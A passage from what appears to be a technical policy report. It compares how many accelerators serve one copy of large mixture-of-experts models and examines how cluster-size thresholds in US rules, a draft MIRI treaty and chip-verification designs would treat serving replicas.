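The TPU 8i has a new network, Boardfly, designed for serving MoE models. In a torus of 1,024 chips arranged 8 × 8 × 16, data may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to reach the farthest chip. This matters little in dense training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but it slows expert traffic, which can go to any chip. Boardfly connects four chips on each board, eight boards in each group and 36 groups in each pod, and data needs at most seven hops to reach any chip. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that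 this cuts latency by up to 50% for communication-heavy workloads.

Google evidently thinks it is worth giving each serving chip fast links to about a thousand others. One replica doesn't have to use all of them, since a group of 32 chips already has 9.2 TB of memory. Huawei also had reasons for building a large supernode besides running one replica across it, such as making it easier to allocate chips among jobs.

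The division between training and serving is not strict either, so a regulator could not rely on the type of chip to tell what a pod is for. Google recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning, which is a stage of training, and Gupta and Mugazambi write that both chips support the whole life cycle of a model. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) reports that Google announced two more systems in November 2026. One of them, the TPU 8tx, is for confidential inference and small-scale training, and Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* notes that the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t.

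The other new system, the TPU 8i Max, puts two 8i chips in one package, which doubles the computing power per package. Google has not stated the pod size for the 8i Max.

### An open model on four Ironwood chips

In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published the first third-party measurements of Ironwood serving a large open-weight model. They tested Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter MoE model, in 8-bit form, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Prefill and decode ran on the same chips.

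The layouts Ibarra and colleagues describe spread the model over eight devices. As on Huawei's Ascend 910C, software treats each of a chip's two dies as a separate device, so eight devices are four chips. The measured rates support this count. With 256 requests in progress, users waited 5.4 seconds for the first token and then received about 20 tokens per second, so a request took about 55 seconds. The system therefore processed roughly 42,000 input and output tokens per second. Ibarra and colleagues report 9,364 tokens per second per chip, which implies four or five chips and rules out eight.

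The smallest standard slice has four chips, and the weights take up only about half its memory. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood's throughput per chip was about 5% higher than that of Nvidia's B200 and B300. At most higher speeds per user, the Nvidia GPUs had higher throughput per chip, though Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Ironwood often cost less per token. At 100 tokens per second per user, they estimate that Ironwood cost $0.181 per million tokens, compared with $0.222 for the B200. These figures depend on their model of what each chip costs to own and run.

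The result shows that a small slice can serve a large model at a competitive cost, but larger replicas may do better once the software improves. Google's software for outside customers still lacked well-optimized disaggregated serving or multi-token prediction. At medium response times, a GB300 rack with separate prefill and decode delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood. Ibarra and colleagues expect Ironwood to catch up, and suggest that its pods could support wider expert parallelism than a 72-GPU rack.

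A rough estimate for DeepSeek-V3's design supports the same conclusion. Ironwood performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 7.3 TB per second from memory, so each expert needs about 316 tokens per step to use the chip's full arithmetic capacity. At 64 requests per chip, the load in the Qwen test, reaching that number would take about 158 Ironwood chips, compared with 103 H200s. Four Ironwood chips would give each expert eight tokens. The estimate ignores communication and uneven demand across experts, so the best slice could be much smaller than 158 chips.

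Few public results are available to test this against. Ironwood's arithmetic units work on blocks of 256 × 256 numbers and waste capacity on models whose dimensions don't fit. DeepSeek's attention, for instance, fits poorly. Ibarra and colleagues argue that it makes sense for Google to start with models that suit the hardware. Google plans to add support for Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters would make it a better test of large replicas than Qwen3.5.

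### What Google and its customers do not disclose

Google does not appear to have published how many chips serve one copy of any Gemini model. It confirms that Gemini runs on TPUs, and Ibarra and colleagues report that Google has long served it with prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Google Cloud says Pathways, the software that runs Google's internal training and inference, can scale the two phases independently, but none of these sources gives the size of either group.

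Anthropic, one of the largest TPU customers, also has not disclosed how many chips serve one copy of its models. Techzine's *Google launches long-awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing* reports that Anthropic will use up to one million TPUs in total, and according to Ibarra and colleagues it uses them mainly for training but also for inference.

These replicas don't have to be very large to hold a model's weights. A hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters would need 53 Ironwood chips to hold its weights in 8-bit form, which is less than one 64-chip cube. In 4-bit form, which the TPU 8i supports directly, 18 TPU 8i chips would be enough. Google or Anthropic could still choose to spread such a model over several cubes.

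## Replicas of eight to sixteen chips, and chips with little memory

Engineers serve DeepSeek's models on 144 or 160 chips, but also on one or two ordinary servers, with some loss of capacity and efficiency. Some new chips have so little memory that a large model fills more than a thousand of them, far more than in any example described so far.

### Recipes for one or two servers

The vLLM project publishes launch settings, called recipes, for popular open-weight models. Its recipe *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1* runs the 671-billion-parameter model on eight H200s or four B200s. The recipe *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro* runs the 1.6-trillion-parameter successor on eight GPUs of any one of several types.

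Two other accounts concern the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. It has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic throughput but 20% more memory bandwidth. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates the limits of a V3.2-style model on 16 H20s, using a production cluster of that size as the example. In August 2026, LMSYS reported measurements of V4-Pro on H20s.

| Model | Chips | Memory per chip | Weights | Source |
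| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 H200 | 141 GB | 8-bit | vLLM |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 B200 | 192 GB | 4-bit | vLLM |
| V4-Pro | 8 H200 | 141 GB | 4-bit experts, the rest 8-bit | vLLM |
| V4-Pro | 8 GB200 | 186 GB | 4-bit experts, the rest 8-bit | vLLM |
| V4-Pro | 8 B300 | about 280 GB | 4-bit experts, the rest 8-bit | vLLM |
| V4-Pro | 8 MI355X | 288 GB | 4-bit experts, the rest 8-bit | vLLM |
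| V3.2-style model | 16 H20 | 96 GB | 8-bit | Liu |
| V4-Pro, decode only | 8, 16 or 32 H20 | 141 GB | 4-bit experts | LMSYS |
| V4-Pro, prefill only | 16 or 32 H20 | 96 GB | 4-bit experts | LMSYS |

The vLLM recipes in the table run prefill and decode on the same chips, so four or eight GPUs make a complete replica. LMSYS runs the two phases on separate chips. Its smallest working replica has 24 GPUs, with 16 for prefill and eight for decode, but LMSYS recommends at least 16 for decode.

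LMSYS also measured 762 tokens per second per GPU, or about 24 per user, on a 16-GPU decode group handling 32 requests per GPU with a context of about 8,000 tokens. A single eight-GPU server working on one request at a time produced up to 271 tokens per second, or 34 per GPU. The best single-request result LMSYS cites for the much more powerful B300 is 384 tokens per second, only 1.42 times as fast.

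### What makes a small replica possible

Storing each weight in fewer bits is the most direct way to shrink a replica. R1's 8-bit weights would nearly fill four B200s, but the 4-bit version leaves about half their memory free. vLLM lists the files of V4-Pro, which stores its experts in 4 bits, at 865 to 893 GB, just over half what the model would take at 8 bits per parameter.

The saving matters most when the replica is small. The H20 has no 4-bit arithmetic units, but LMSYS stores the experts in 4 bits and computes in 8 bits. Compared with 8-bit weights, this left 4.47 times as much room for KV cache in a decode group of 16 GPUs and 1.71 times as much in a group of 32. The two groups also divide the model differently, but most of the gap comes from the share of memory the weights occupy. On 16 GPUs, 8-bit weights take about 100 GB of each GPU's 141 GB, while weights with 4-bit experts take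 about 55 GB.

A smaller KV cache, such as V4-Pro's, helps in the same way. LMSYS stored some of the data that accompanies the cache more compactly, which raised capacity by another factor of 2.27. Memory is still tight on eight H200s, where vLLM limits the context to 800,000 tokens.

More memory per chip can halve the minimum number of chips per replica. A tray of four GB200s has about 744 GB of memory. According to vLLM, V4-Pro doesn't fit on one tray, so vLLM's recipe uses two, or eight chips. Four GB300s have about 1,100 GB and can hold the model.

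The H20's weak arithmetic also makes a small replica more economical. Liu puts the H20's ridge point at about 74 operations per byte in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with about 590 for the H100. Each token needs two operations per byte of 8-bit weights, so an expert needs only 37 tokens per step to use an H20's full arithmetic capacity, but 295 to use an H100's. By the earlier formula for DeepSeek-V3's design, 16 H20s reach full capacity with 74 requests per GPU. Sixteen H100s would need 590 requests per GPU, far more than their memory can hold. An operator whose chips have weaker arithmetic but large, fast memory therefore has less reason to build a large group. Huawei's Ascend chips are closer to the H100 in this respect, with about three quarters of its arithmetic throughput.

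### What the operator gives up

Capacity depends not only on the number of chips but also on how the operator divides the model across them. Liu compares two layouts on the same 16 H20s, using 8,192-token requests.

| Layout on 16 H20s | Most requests at once | Speed limit for a single user, tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor parallelism throughout | 70 | 205 |
| Data-parallel attention and expert parallelism | 644 | 85 |

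The second layout holds about nine times as many requests because it does not duplicate the KV cache on every GPU, though each GPU needs its own copy of the attention weights. vLLM gives a similar estimate for one AMD server, where separate caches on eight GPUs provide roughly eight times the capacity.

Tensor parallelism is faster for a single user. All 16 GPUs share the reading of the weights, which takes about 0.6 milliseconds per token, and the 122 exchanges between them take 4 milliseconds. In the other layout, one GPU must read all the attention weights for that user, and the slower expert exchanges add 7 milliseconds. Liu calculated these figures from hardware specifications and measured communication speeds, and has not yet checked them against a running service. Still, they plausibly explain why operators with identical hardware have chosen opposite layouts.

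LMSYS provides the closest like-for-like comparison of a small decode group with a large one. It ran V4-Pro on 16 and 32 H20s with the same software, weights and way of dividing the model. The table shows the highest load tested at each context length. At the three shorter lengths, both groups handled the same number of requests per GPU.

| Context, tokens | Requests per GPU, 16 GPUs | Requests per GPU, 32 GPUs | Tokens per second per GPU, 16 GPUs | Tokens per second per GPU, 32 GPUs |
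| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4K | 32 | 32 | 760 | 703 |
| 32K | 32 | 32 | 723 | 602 |
| 128K | 16 | 16 | 519 | 488 |
| 256K | 8 | 16 | 341 | 458 |
| 512K | 4 | 8 | 199 | 303 |
| 1M | 2 | 4 | 107 | 177 |

With contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, the 16-GPU group is 6% to 20% more efficient at these loads, because more of its expert traffic stays within a server. From 256,000 tokens, the 32-GPU group has twice as much room for requests on each GPU, because each GPU holds fewer experts. At full load with long contexts, the 32-GPU group also produces 34% to 67% more tokens per GPU, although LMSYS describes the 16-GPU group as the efficient option and the 32-GPU group as the one with more capacity. Each user of the larger group receives tokens more slowly (29 per second instead of 43 at 256,000 tokens of context).

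These measurements support the simulated B200 results, in which large replicas gained an advantage as sequences got longer. They also imply that an operator limited to 16 of these GPUs per decode group would lose nothing on ordinary conversations and up to roughly 40% of its throughput on very long ones.

In prefill, the larger group mainly saves time. A prompt of one million tokens took 79 seconds on 16 GPUs and 44 seconds on 32, but the smaller group processed about 10% more tokens per GPU. LMSYS splits each expert's weights across all eight GPUs in a server instead of placing whole experts on different GPUs. This requires more communication, but no GPU has to wait for another that holds a heavily used expert.

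A single server has the least room for requests. Eight H20s can hold only one request with a million tokens of context, and 16 can hold four under the low-latency layout that LMSYS recommends.

### Chips that keep the weights on the chip

Every accelerator discussed so far except Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX keeps the weights in HBM, next to the processor. Groq, whose technology the LPX uses, designed its processors (LPUs) to work mainly from memory on the chip itself, which is much faster but takes up far more silicon per byte. According to Nvidia, each Groq 3 LPU has 500 MB of this memory and reads it at 150 TB per second. At that speed, the LPU can read all of it in about 3 microseconds, whereas an H200 takes 29 milliseconds to read its 141 GB of HBM.

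The drawback is the number of chips needed. A rack of 256 LPUs has 128 GB of memory in total. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* points out that this is less than a single mainstream GPU has. The 8-bit weights of DeepSeek-V3 would fit on five H200s but would fill 1,342 LPUs, or more than five racks. V4-Pro, at 865 GB, would fill 1,730 LPUs.

Leaving attention to the GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack, as Nvidia plans, barely reduces the number of LPUs needed, since the experts contain nearly all of a large MoE model's parameters. The LPUs in the 328-chip combination described earlier, with one rack of each kind, can hold experts with about 256 billion parameters in 4-bit form. An operator would need about seven LPX racks to keep all of V4-Pro's experts on-chip. Nvidia says the LPUs' direct links can extend across racks. Each LPX rack also has 12 TB of ordinary memory for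 large models, so an operator could use fewer racks, but reading weights from that memory would lose much of the speed that justifies the design.

NVIDIA claims that, at 400 tokens per second per user, the combination produces up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Its example is a two-trillion-parameter model, whose 4-bit weights would fill about 2,000 LPUs.

The first Groq chip had even less memory, just under 250 MB according to More Than Moore. *Inside the LPU* (Ling, August 2025) reports that Groq was already serving Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model. If Groq kept all the weights on chips of that first generation, it needed more than 2,000 of them even at 4 bits per parameter.

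Cerebras also uses on-chip memory but makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that the company was serving Kimi K2.6, also a one-trillion-parameter model, to business customers at nearly 1,000 tokens per second per user. Cerebras says it stores the weights in their original 4-bit form, spreads them across several wafers and passes intermediate results from one wafer to the next. The wafer in its CS-3 system has 44 GB of on-chip memory. The next table gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold the roughly 500 GB of 4-bit weights in a one-trillion-parameter model.

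| Chip | Memory for weights | Chips to hold 500 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB, on-chip | 1,000 |
| Cerebras wafer (CS-3) | 44 GB, on-chip | 12 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB, HBM | 4 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB, HBM | 2 |

The same model could occupy two chips or a thousand, depending on the chip. These counts are the minimum needed to fit the model in memory, and an operator would need more chips of either kind to hold the KV cache. Cerebras' next system, the CS-4, may make it easier to use many wafers together. SemiAnalysis reports that it allows direct links between wafers, with a delay of 2 microseconds, compared with 5 microseconds through the CS-3's switches.

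The number of chips is therefore a poor guide to a model's size or capability. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that an LPX system ran Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, at 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context. That speed comes from a private test service, while the competing results came from live public ones. In 8-bit form, Gemma 4's weights alone would fill 62 LPUs, whereas eight H200s can serve V4-Pro, which has over 50 times as many parameters.

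Chip count is also a poor measure of computing power. By NVIDIA's figures, the 256 LPUs in an LPX rack perform 315 PFLOPS, less than the 360 PFLOPS of dense 8-bit arithmetic from the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack.

### Replica size as a setting

Operators can calculate the best configuration for their traffic and change it when the traffic changes. Pandey and colleagues developed a method called OSplit that chooses how many GPUs to assign to prefill and decode, and how many GPUs each instance should have. The best ratio is

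prefill GPUs / decode GPUs = *P* / (*O* × *D*)

where *P* is the GPU time needed to prefill one request, *D* is the GPU time needed for one output token, and *O* is the average number of output tokens. The method estimates *P* and *D* from the properties of the model and the chip, discards configurations that don't fit in memory, and then looks for the best combination of whole instances.

Pandey and colleagues tested every possible split of a server's eight H100s, using two small models that fit on one GPU. The best number of prefill GPUs varied widely.

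| Average prompt and answer, in tokens | Best number of prefill GPUs out of 8, Llama 3.1 8B | Best number of prefill GPUs out of 8, Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 and 2,048 | 1 | 1 |
| 8,192 and 700 | 4 | 3 |
| 32,768 and 256 | 6 | 6 |

OSplit chose the best split in all six cases, although its throughput predictions were typically off by 4% to 27%. An error that affects both phases equally cancels out of the ratio, so the method can choose well without predicting throughput accurately. An existing tool that relies on measured performance data chose the same six splits, but OSplit needs no such measurements for each type of GPU, and a search takes less than a second on one processor core.

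An operator who kept one ratio for all workloads would lose an estimated 41% to 43% of the achievable throughput on the workload that ratio suited least, according to the method. On the GB300 rack, Pandey and colleagues checked the predicted memory capacity and time per step, but did not measure how throughput varied with the split. The predicted time per step was off by an average of 20% for prefill and 17% for decode. The evidence for larger systems is therefore weaker than for a single server.

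Changing the size of a running expert-parallel group has been slow because the serving software normally has to rebuild much of its state. *FastEEP* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical start-up with a small DeepSeek model took 126 seconds. Loading the weights took only 10 seconds, and most of the rest was spent starting processes, connecting the GPUs and preparing programs to run on them.

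FastEEP sets up an instance once for the largest number of GPUs it may use. To shrink the instance, the system moves the experts to the remaining GPUs and frees the memory of the others, but keeps their processes and connections ready. The freed GPUs can then do other work and rejoin later. Feng and colleagues tested resizing between 4, 8, 12 and 16 H20s with six models.

| Method | Time to change size | Pause in output, 8 to 4 GPUs | Pause in output, 4 to 8 GPUs |
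| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastEEP | 4.2–13.4 s | 4.2 s | 7.3 s |
| vLLM's existing resizing feature | 36.4–92.0 s | 31 s | 44 s |
| Full restart | 126–293 s | 141 s | 149 s |

The pauses were measured in a test in which the instance kept serving requests. In another test, two models shared GPUs. Four of the first model's eight GPUs were moved to the second, and two were later moved back when demand for the first model rose, without restarting either model.

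The best group size depended on demand. With four simultaneous requests, Qwen3-30B produced 1% to 12% fewer tokens per second on 16 GPUs than on four. With 256 requests, it produced 1.85 to 2.30 times as many on 16 GPUs as on four, but only about half as many per GPU. This model fits on one GPU, so it has less to gain from a large group than DeepSeek's models do.

Feng and colleagues tested the design on no more than 16 GPUs, and an instance cannot grow beyond the maximum set when it starts. They have submitted the code to vLLM and expect the design to work on larger clusters. If it does, a replica could change size several times an hour, and a count of its chips would be accurate only at the moment of inspection.

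## Rules that set a cluster-size threshold

The size of a replica matters to a regulator only if some rule imposes a duty to report, monitoring by inspectors or a ban once a cluster reaches a set number of connected chips. None of the definitions below treats a large cluster as evidence that training is under way, though a rule could.

Two of them come from the US government. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) in October 2023, and the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to implement it (Federal Register, 2024). The other two concern treaties that don't exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt development of AI far more capable than humans.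 *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to detect violations of such a treaty.

| Rule or proposal | Operative words | What crossing the line triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | "networking of over 100 Gbit/s" and 10^20 operations per second "for training AI" | A report of the cluster's existence, location and computing power |
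| Commerce Department's proposed rule | "greater than 300 Gbit/s" and more than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" | A quarterly notice, followed by questions |
| Scher and colleagues | "greater than 16 H100-equivalents" | Declaration of the site and continuous monitoring |
| Wasil and colleagues | "a maximum computing capacity limit or networking limit" | A violation of the treaty |

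### The US reporting rules

The executive order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report it, but they did not need permission to build or use it. The Commerce Department was supposed to define these clusters, and the order supplied an interim definition until it did. That definition covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by a fast network. If one machine is linked to a second and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster. Independent replicas on one network would therefore count together even if they never exchanged data, so a cluster under this definition is closer to the serving fleet in a building than to a single replica.

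The order separately required reports from companies that developed powerful models. Its interim threshold covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about 23 days at half speed. The cluster threshold is therefore roughly the size needed to finish a reportable training run in less than a month.

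Another provision directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of this size. Here the cluster threshold narrowed the reporting duty, because both thresholds had to be met. Under a literal reading, a customer could have avoided being reported by splitting the training run between two data centres that were each below the cluster threshold.

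In its own proposal of September 2024, the Commerce Department dropped the single-datacentre condition and raised the network speed to 300 Gbit/s. DeepSeek's InfiniBand links, at 50 GB/s (400 Gbit/s), exceed both the old and new speeds. Owners would have notified the department every quarter, including about clusters they planned to acquire within six months, and then had 30 days to answer its questions. The department would have had to ask about training, the ownership of model weights and the results of safety tests, so it would have asked about training even if the owner used the cluster only to serve models.

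The department said it needed to know which companies had "the computing hardware necessary to develop" powerful models. In other words, it treated a large cluster as a sign that a company could train such a model, and then asked whether the company was doing so. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

The Commerce Department had not finalized its rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction the rule was meant to implement.

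The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, measures size by electric power. It covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Its purpose is to speed up construction, which does not require separating training from serving.

### How many chips reach 10^20 operations per second

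A GB200 NVL72 rack performs about 3.6 × 10^17 dense 8-bit operations per second, so reaching the threshold of 10^20 takes about 278 racks, or 20,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. The table gives the number of chips at other precisions where the rate is available.

| Chip | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense | 4-bit, dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | |
| Nvidia GB200 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
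| Nvidia GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Google Ironwood | | 21,700 | |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | | 67,000 | |

In 8-bit arithmetic, reaching the threshold would take 173 of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 machines. Two full Ironwood pods, with 18,432 chips in total, would fall just below it.

The executive order did not specify a precision or whether sparse rates count. The words "for training AI" suggest the 16-bit and 8-bit formats that developers commonly use in training, but a "theoretical maximum" could also mean the chip's highest rate in any format. At the sparse 4-bit rate that Nvidia advertises, only 5,000 GB200s, or 69 racks, would reach the threshold. The number of chips needed varies by a factor of eight across these readings.

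The Commerce Department's proposal would have removed some of this ambiguity. It excluded sparse rates and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry does. But it also did not specify the precision, which still changes the rate by a factor of four for the GB200 and six for the GB300.

Even at a fixed precision, it takes fewer chips to reach the threshold as chips improve. In 16-bit arithmetic, it takes 101,000 H100 chips or 40,000 of the newer GB200 chips. The order required the Commerce Department to update the definitions regularly, which would have allowed the department to correct for this.

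### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with a much lower threshold and heavier consequences. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, governments would have to locate every "covered chip cluster" and bring it into a declared facility. They would register the type, number, location and connections of the chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously. Owners could keep the chips and continue running existing models, but would have to switch the chips off if inspectors could not verify how they were being used.

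The draft's bans apply to training. Developers could not use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. Training runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit for a new model.

Under the draft, unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This legal presumption concerns the purpose of an illegal training run, and possessing a large cluster does not trigger it.

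A cluster can exceed 16 H100-equivalents in either computing power or memory. One H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 80 GB of memory, so the limits are 15,824 trillion operations per second and 1,280 GB. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on the same job. The executive order required both a shared location and a fast network, but here any one condition is enough, so three H100 servers in one building would be a covered cluster even if they were not connected.

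The draft handles numerical precision better than the US rules do. It multiplies a chip's dense rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each input, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 for an H100. On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the rate, so the product stays the same. A GB200 scores 40,000 (about 2.5 H100-equivalents) at 16, 8 or 4 bits. The GB300's 4-bit arithmetic is unusually fast, so it scores 40,000 at 8 bits but 60,000 at 4 bits, and the draft does not specify which score applies.

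The table shows how many chips of each type could stay outside declared facilities. It uses 8-bit or 16-bit scores.

| Chip | H100-equivalents of computing power | Most chips by computing power | Most chips by memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 80 GB | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| H200, 141 GB | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| H20, 96 GB | 0.15 | about 107 | 13 |
| B200, 192 GB | 2.3 | 7 | 6 |
| GB200, 186 GB | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
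| GB300, about 280 GB | 2.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Ironwood, 192 GB | 2.3 | 6 | 6 |

The lower of the two numbers applies. An owner could therefore keep one server with eight H200s, but a single server with eight B200s would be a covered cluster. A GB200 NVL72 rack counts as about 182 H100-equivalents and a CloudMatrix384 as about 290. Scher and colleagues name both as examples of clusters over the limit.

The memory limit is meant to prevent developers from secretly spreading a training run over many small clusters. But memory is also what a serving system needs most, so the limit most restricts chips that are better suited to serving than to training. An owner could keep about 107 H20s outside a declared facility if only computing power counted, but the memory limit lowers that to 13.

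### The dispute over whether 16 is too low

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long an undeclared cluster would take to break the training ban. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the theoretical rate:

time = 10^24 / (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

An undeclared cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring starts. By the same formula, it would reach the 10^23 limit on further training of an existing model in 73 days. The cluster limit is therefore a much weaker safeguard against violations of the further-training limit.

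The other reasons are practical. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. They still accept that the limit might have to come down to eight.

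In an online discussion of the draft, one reader objected that a threshold of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years in 16-bit arithmetic. Since models trained on that scale had not caused a catastrophe, the reader proposed allowing 64 H100s. Even if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to match the largest runs.

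The MIRI team replied that the disagreement came largely from the training limit, since 5 × 10^26 is 500 times 10^24. The team also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the reader's times. On that assumption, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about six months, so the reader's proposal would make the draft's training ban much easier to break.

The real dispute is therefore about how much training is dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low limits because the answer is fundamentally uncertain. The reader's argument also depends on algorithmic progress being slow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about two years and a 500-fold reduction less than six.

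The draft would restrict AI research in order to slow this progress. A limit of 64 H100s might be safe for decades if the restrictions worked well enough, but even 16 would soon be too many if they failed. To keep pace with a threefold improvement each year, a limit of 16 would have to fall below two after two years.

### Capacity and networking limits without numbers

Wasil and colleagues consider treaties under which a data centre would be illegal if it exceeded a limit on computing capacity or networking, whatever its chips were doing. They leave both limits for the treaty to set and focus on how to detect violations.

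Inspectors could count chips, compare their identifiers with a declared inventory and check the site's total computing rate. Governments could also estimate that rate from the site's power consumption, though Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. An operator could try to avoid detection by splitting the chips among several smaller sites.

They also suggest building the check into the chips, using firmware (the low-level software on a chip or network card) that could send an alert when too many chips are connected. As a precedent, they mention Nvidia GPUs that could detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and suggest that similar methods could reveal unauthorized training. Of the proposals discussed here, this comes closest to treating the number of connected chips as a sign of training. But a large serving replica would also trigger an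 alert based only on that number.

A limit on bandwidth between chips might separate training from serving better than a limit on the number of chips. Training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than serving, so Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body restrict traffic between chips so that operators could serve models but not train them.

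## Verification designs that allow a pod and cap its outside traffic

A limit on traffic between copies of a model can separate training from serving because the copies communicate far more in training. During training, each copy processes its own share of the data and calculates gradients, which indicate how to adjust every weight. The copies then exchange and average their gradients, usually after every step. In 16-bit form, the gradients of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 GB. Copies that serve users don't exchange data with each other. They only receive prompts and return answers, which take about two bytes per token.

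Several verification proposals rely on this difference. They would let the chips in a group, called a pod, communicate freely with each other but restrict the pod's traffic with everything outside it. A pod large enough to hold one copy of a model could serve it well, but if a developer tried to train one model across hundreds of pods, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Inspectors would check cables, network equipment and traffic volumes, without needing to see the model's weights or users' conversations.

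Kulp and co-authors at the research institute RAND introduced the idea in 2024 as "Fixed Set". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated an example pod size and cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried a cap on real GPUs. The most recent design, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, applies the idea to Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The table compares the three later proposals.

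| Proposal | Chips per pod | Cap in each direction | Cap per chip | What the pod has to serve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s) | 1 KB/s | A 405-billion-parameter model that needs about ten chips to hold its weights |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s, in a test | 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) | 500 KB/s | Models that fit on one or two chips |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 125 MB/s (1 Gbit/s) | 1.7 MB/s | A model with an assumed 6 trillion parameters |

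The cap per chip varies by a factor of almost 1,800, mainly because the proposals make different assumptions about how fast chips process tokens and what kind of content users send.

### The Fixed Set

In a Fixed Set, each chip is allowed to connect only to the other chips in its pod. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. A tamper-resistant component would attest to the connections. The chips would test themselves for changes, such as altered firmware or an additional chip in the pod, and stop working if they found any. The paper lists the right pod size and outside bandwidth as open research questions.

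They also describe a more flexible alternative, an adjustable cap. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and exchange data only with chips whose identity it could check, up to a maximum number that only a regulator could change. An approved developer could then build a large training cluster from the same chips that others use in small groups. But the cap would not distinguish serving from training, so the regulator would have to decide case by case who needs a large group and for what.

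Both versions need something to enforce the limit. The software that manages a cluster has a record of how all the chips are connected, but the cluster's owner may be able to alter that software easily. Chips and network switches may be harder to alter, but they usually have information only about the devices directly connected to them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and giving the keys only to permitted members of the group. The H100 already has dedicated hardware to encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor, but future chips would probably need similar hardware for their NVLink connections.

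Broken chips are a particular problem for a Fixed Set, because chips in large clusters fail often enough to need replacing, and a pod that accepts replacements needs a secure way to tell them from unauthorized additions. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that tampering with a few devices might be enough to link separate pods.

### A pod of 128 chips and a cap of one megabit per second

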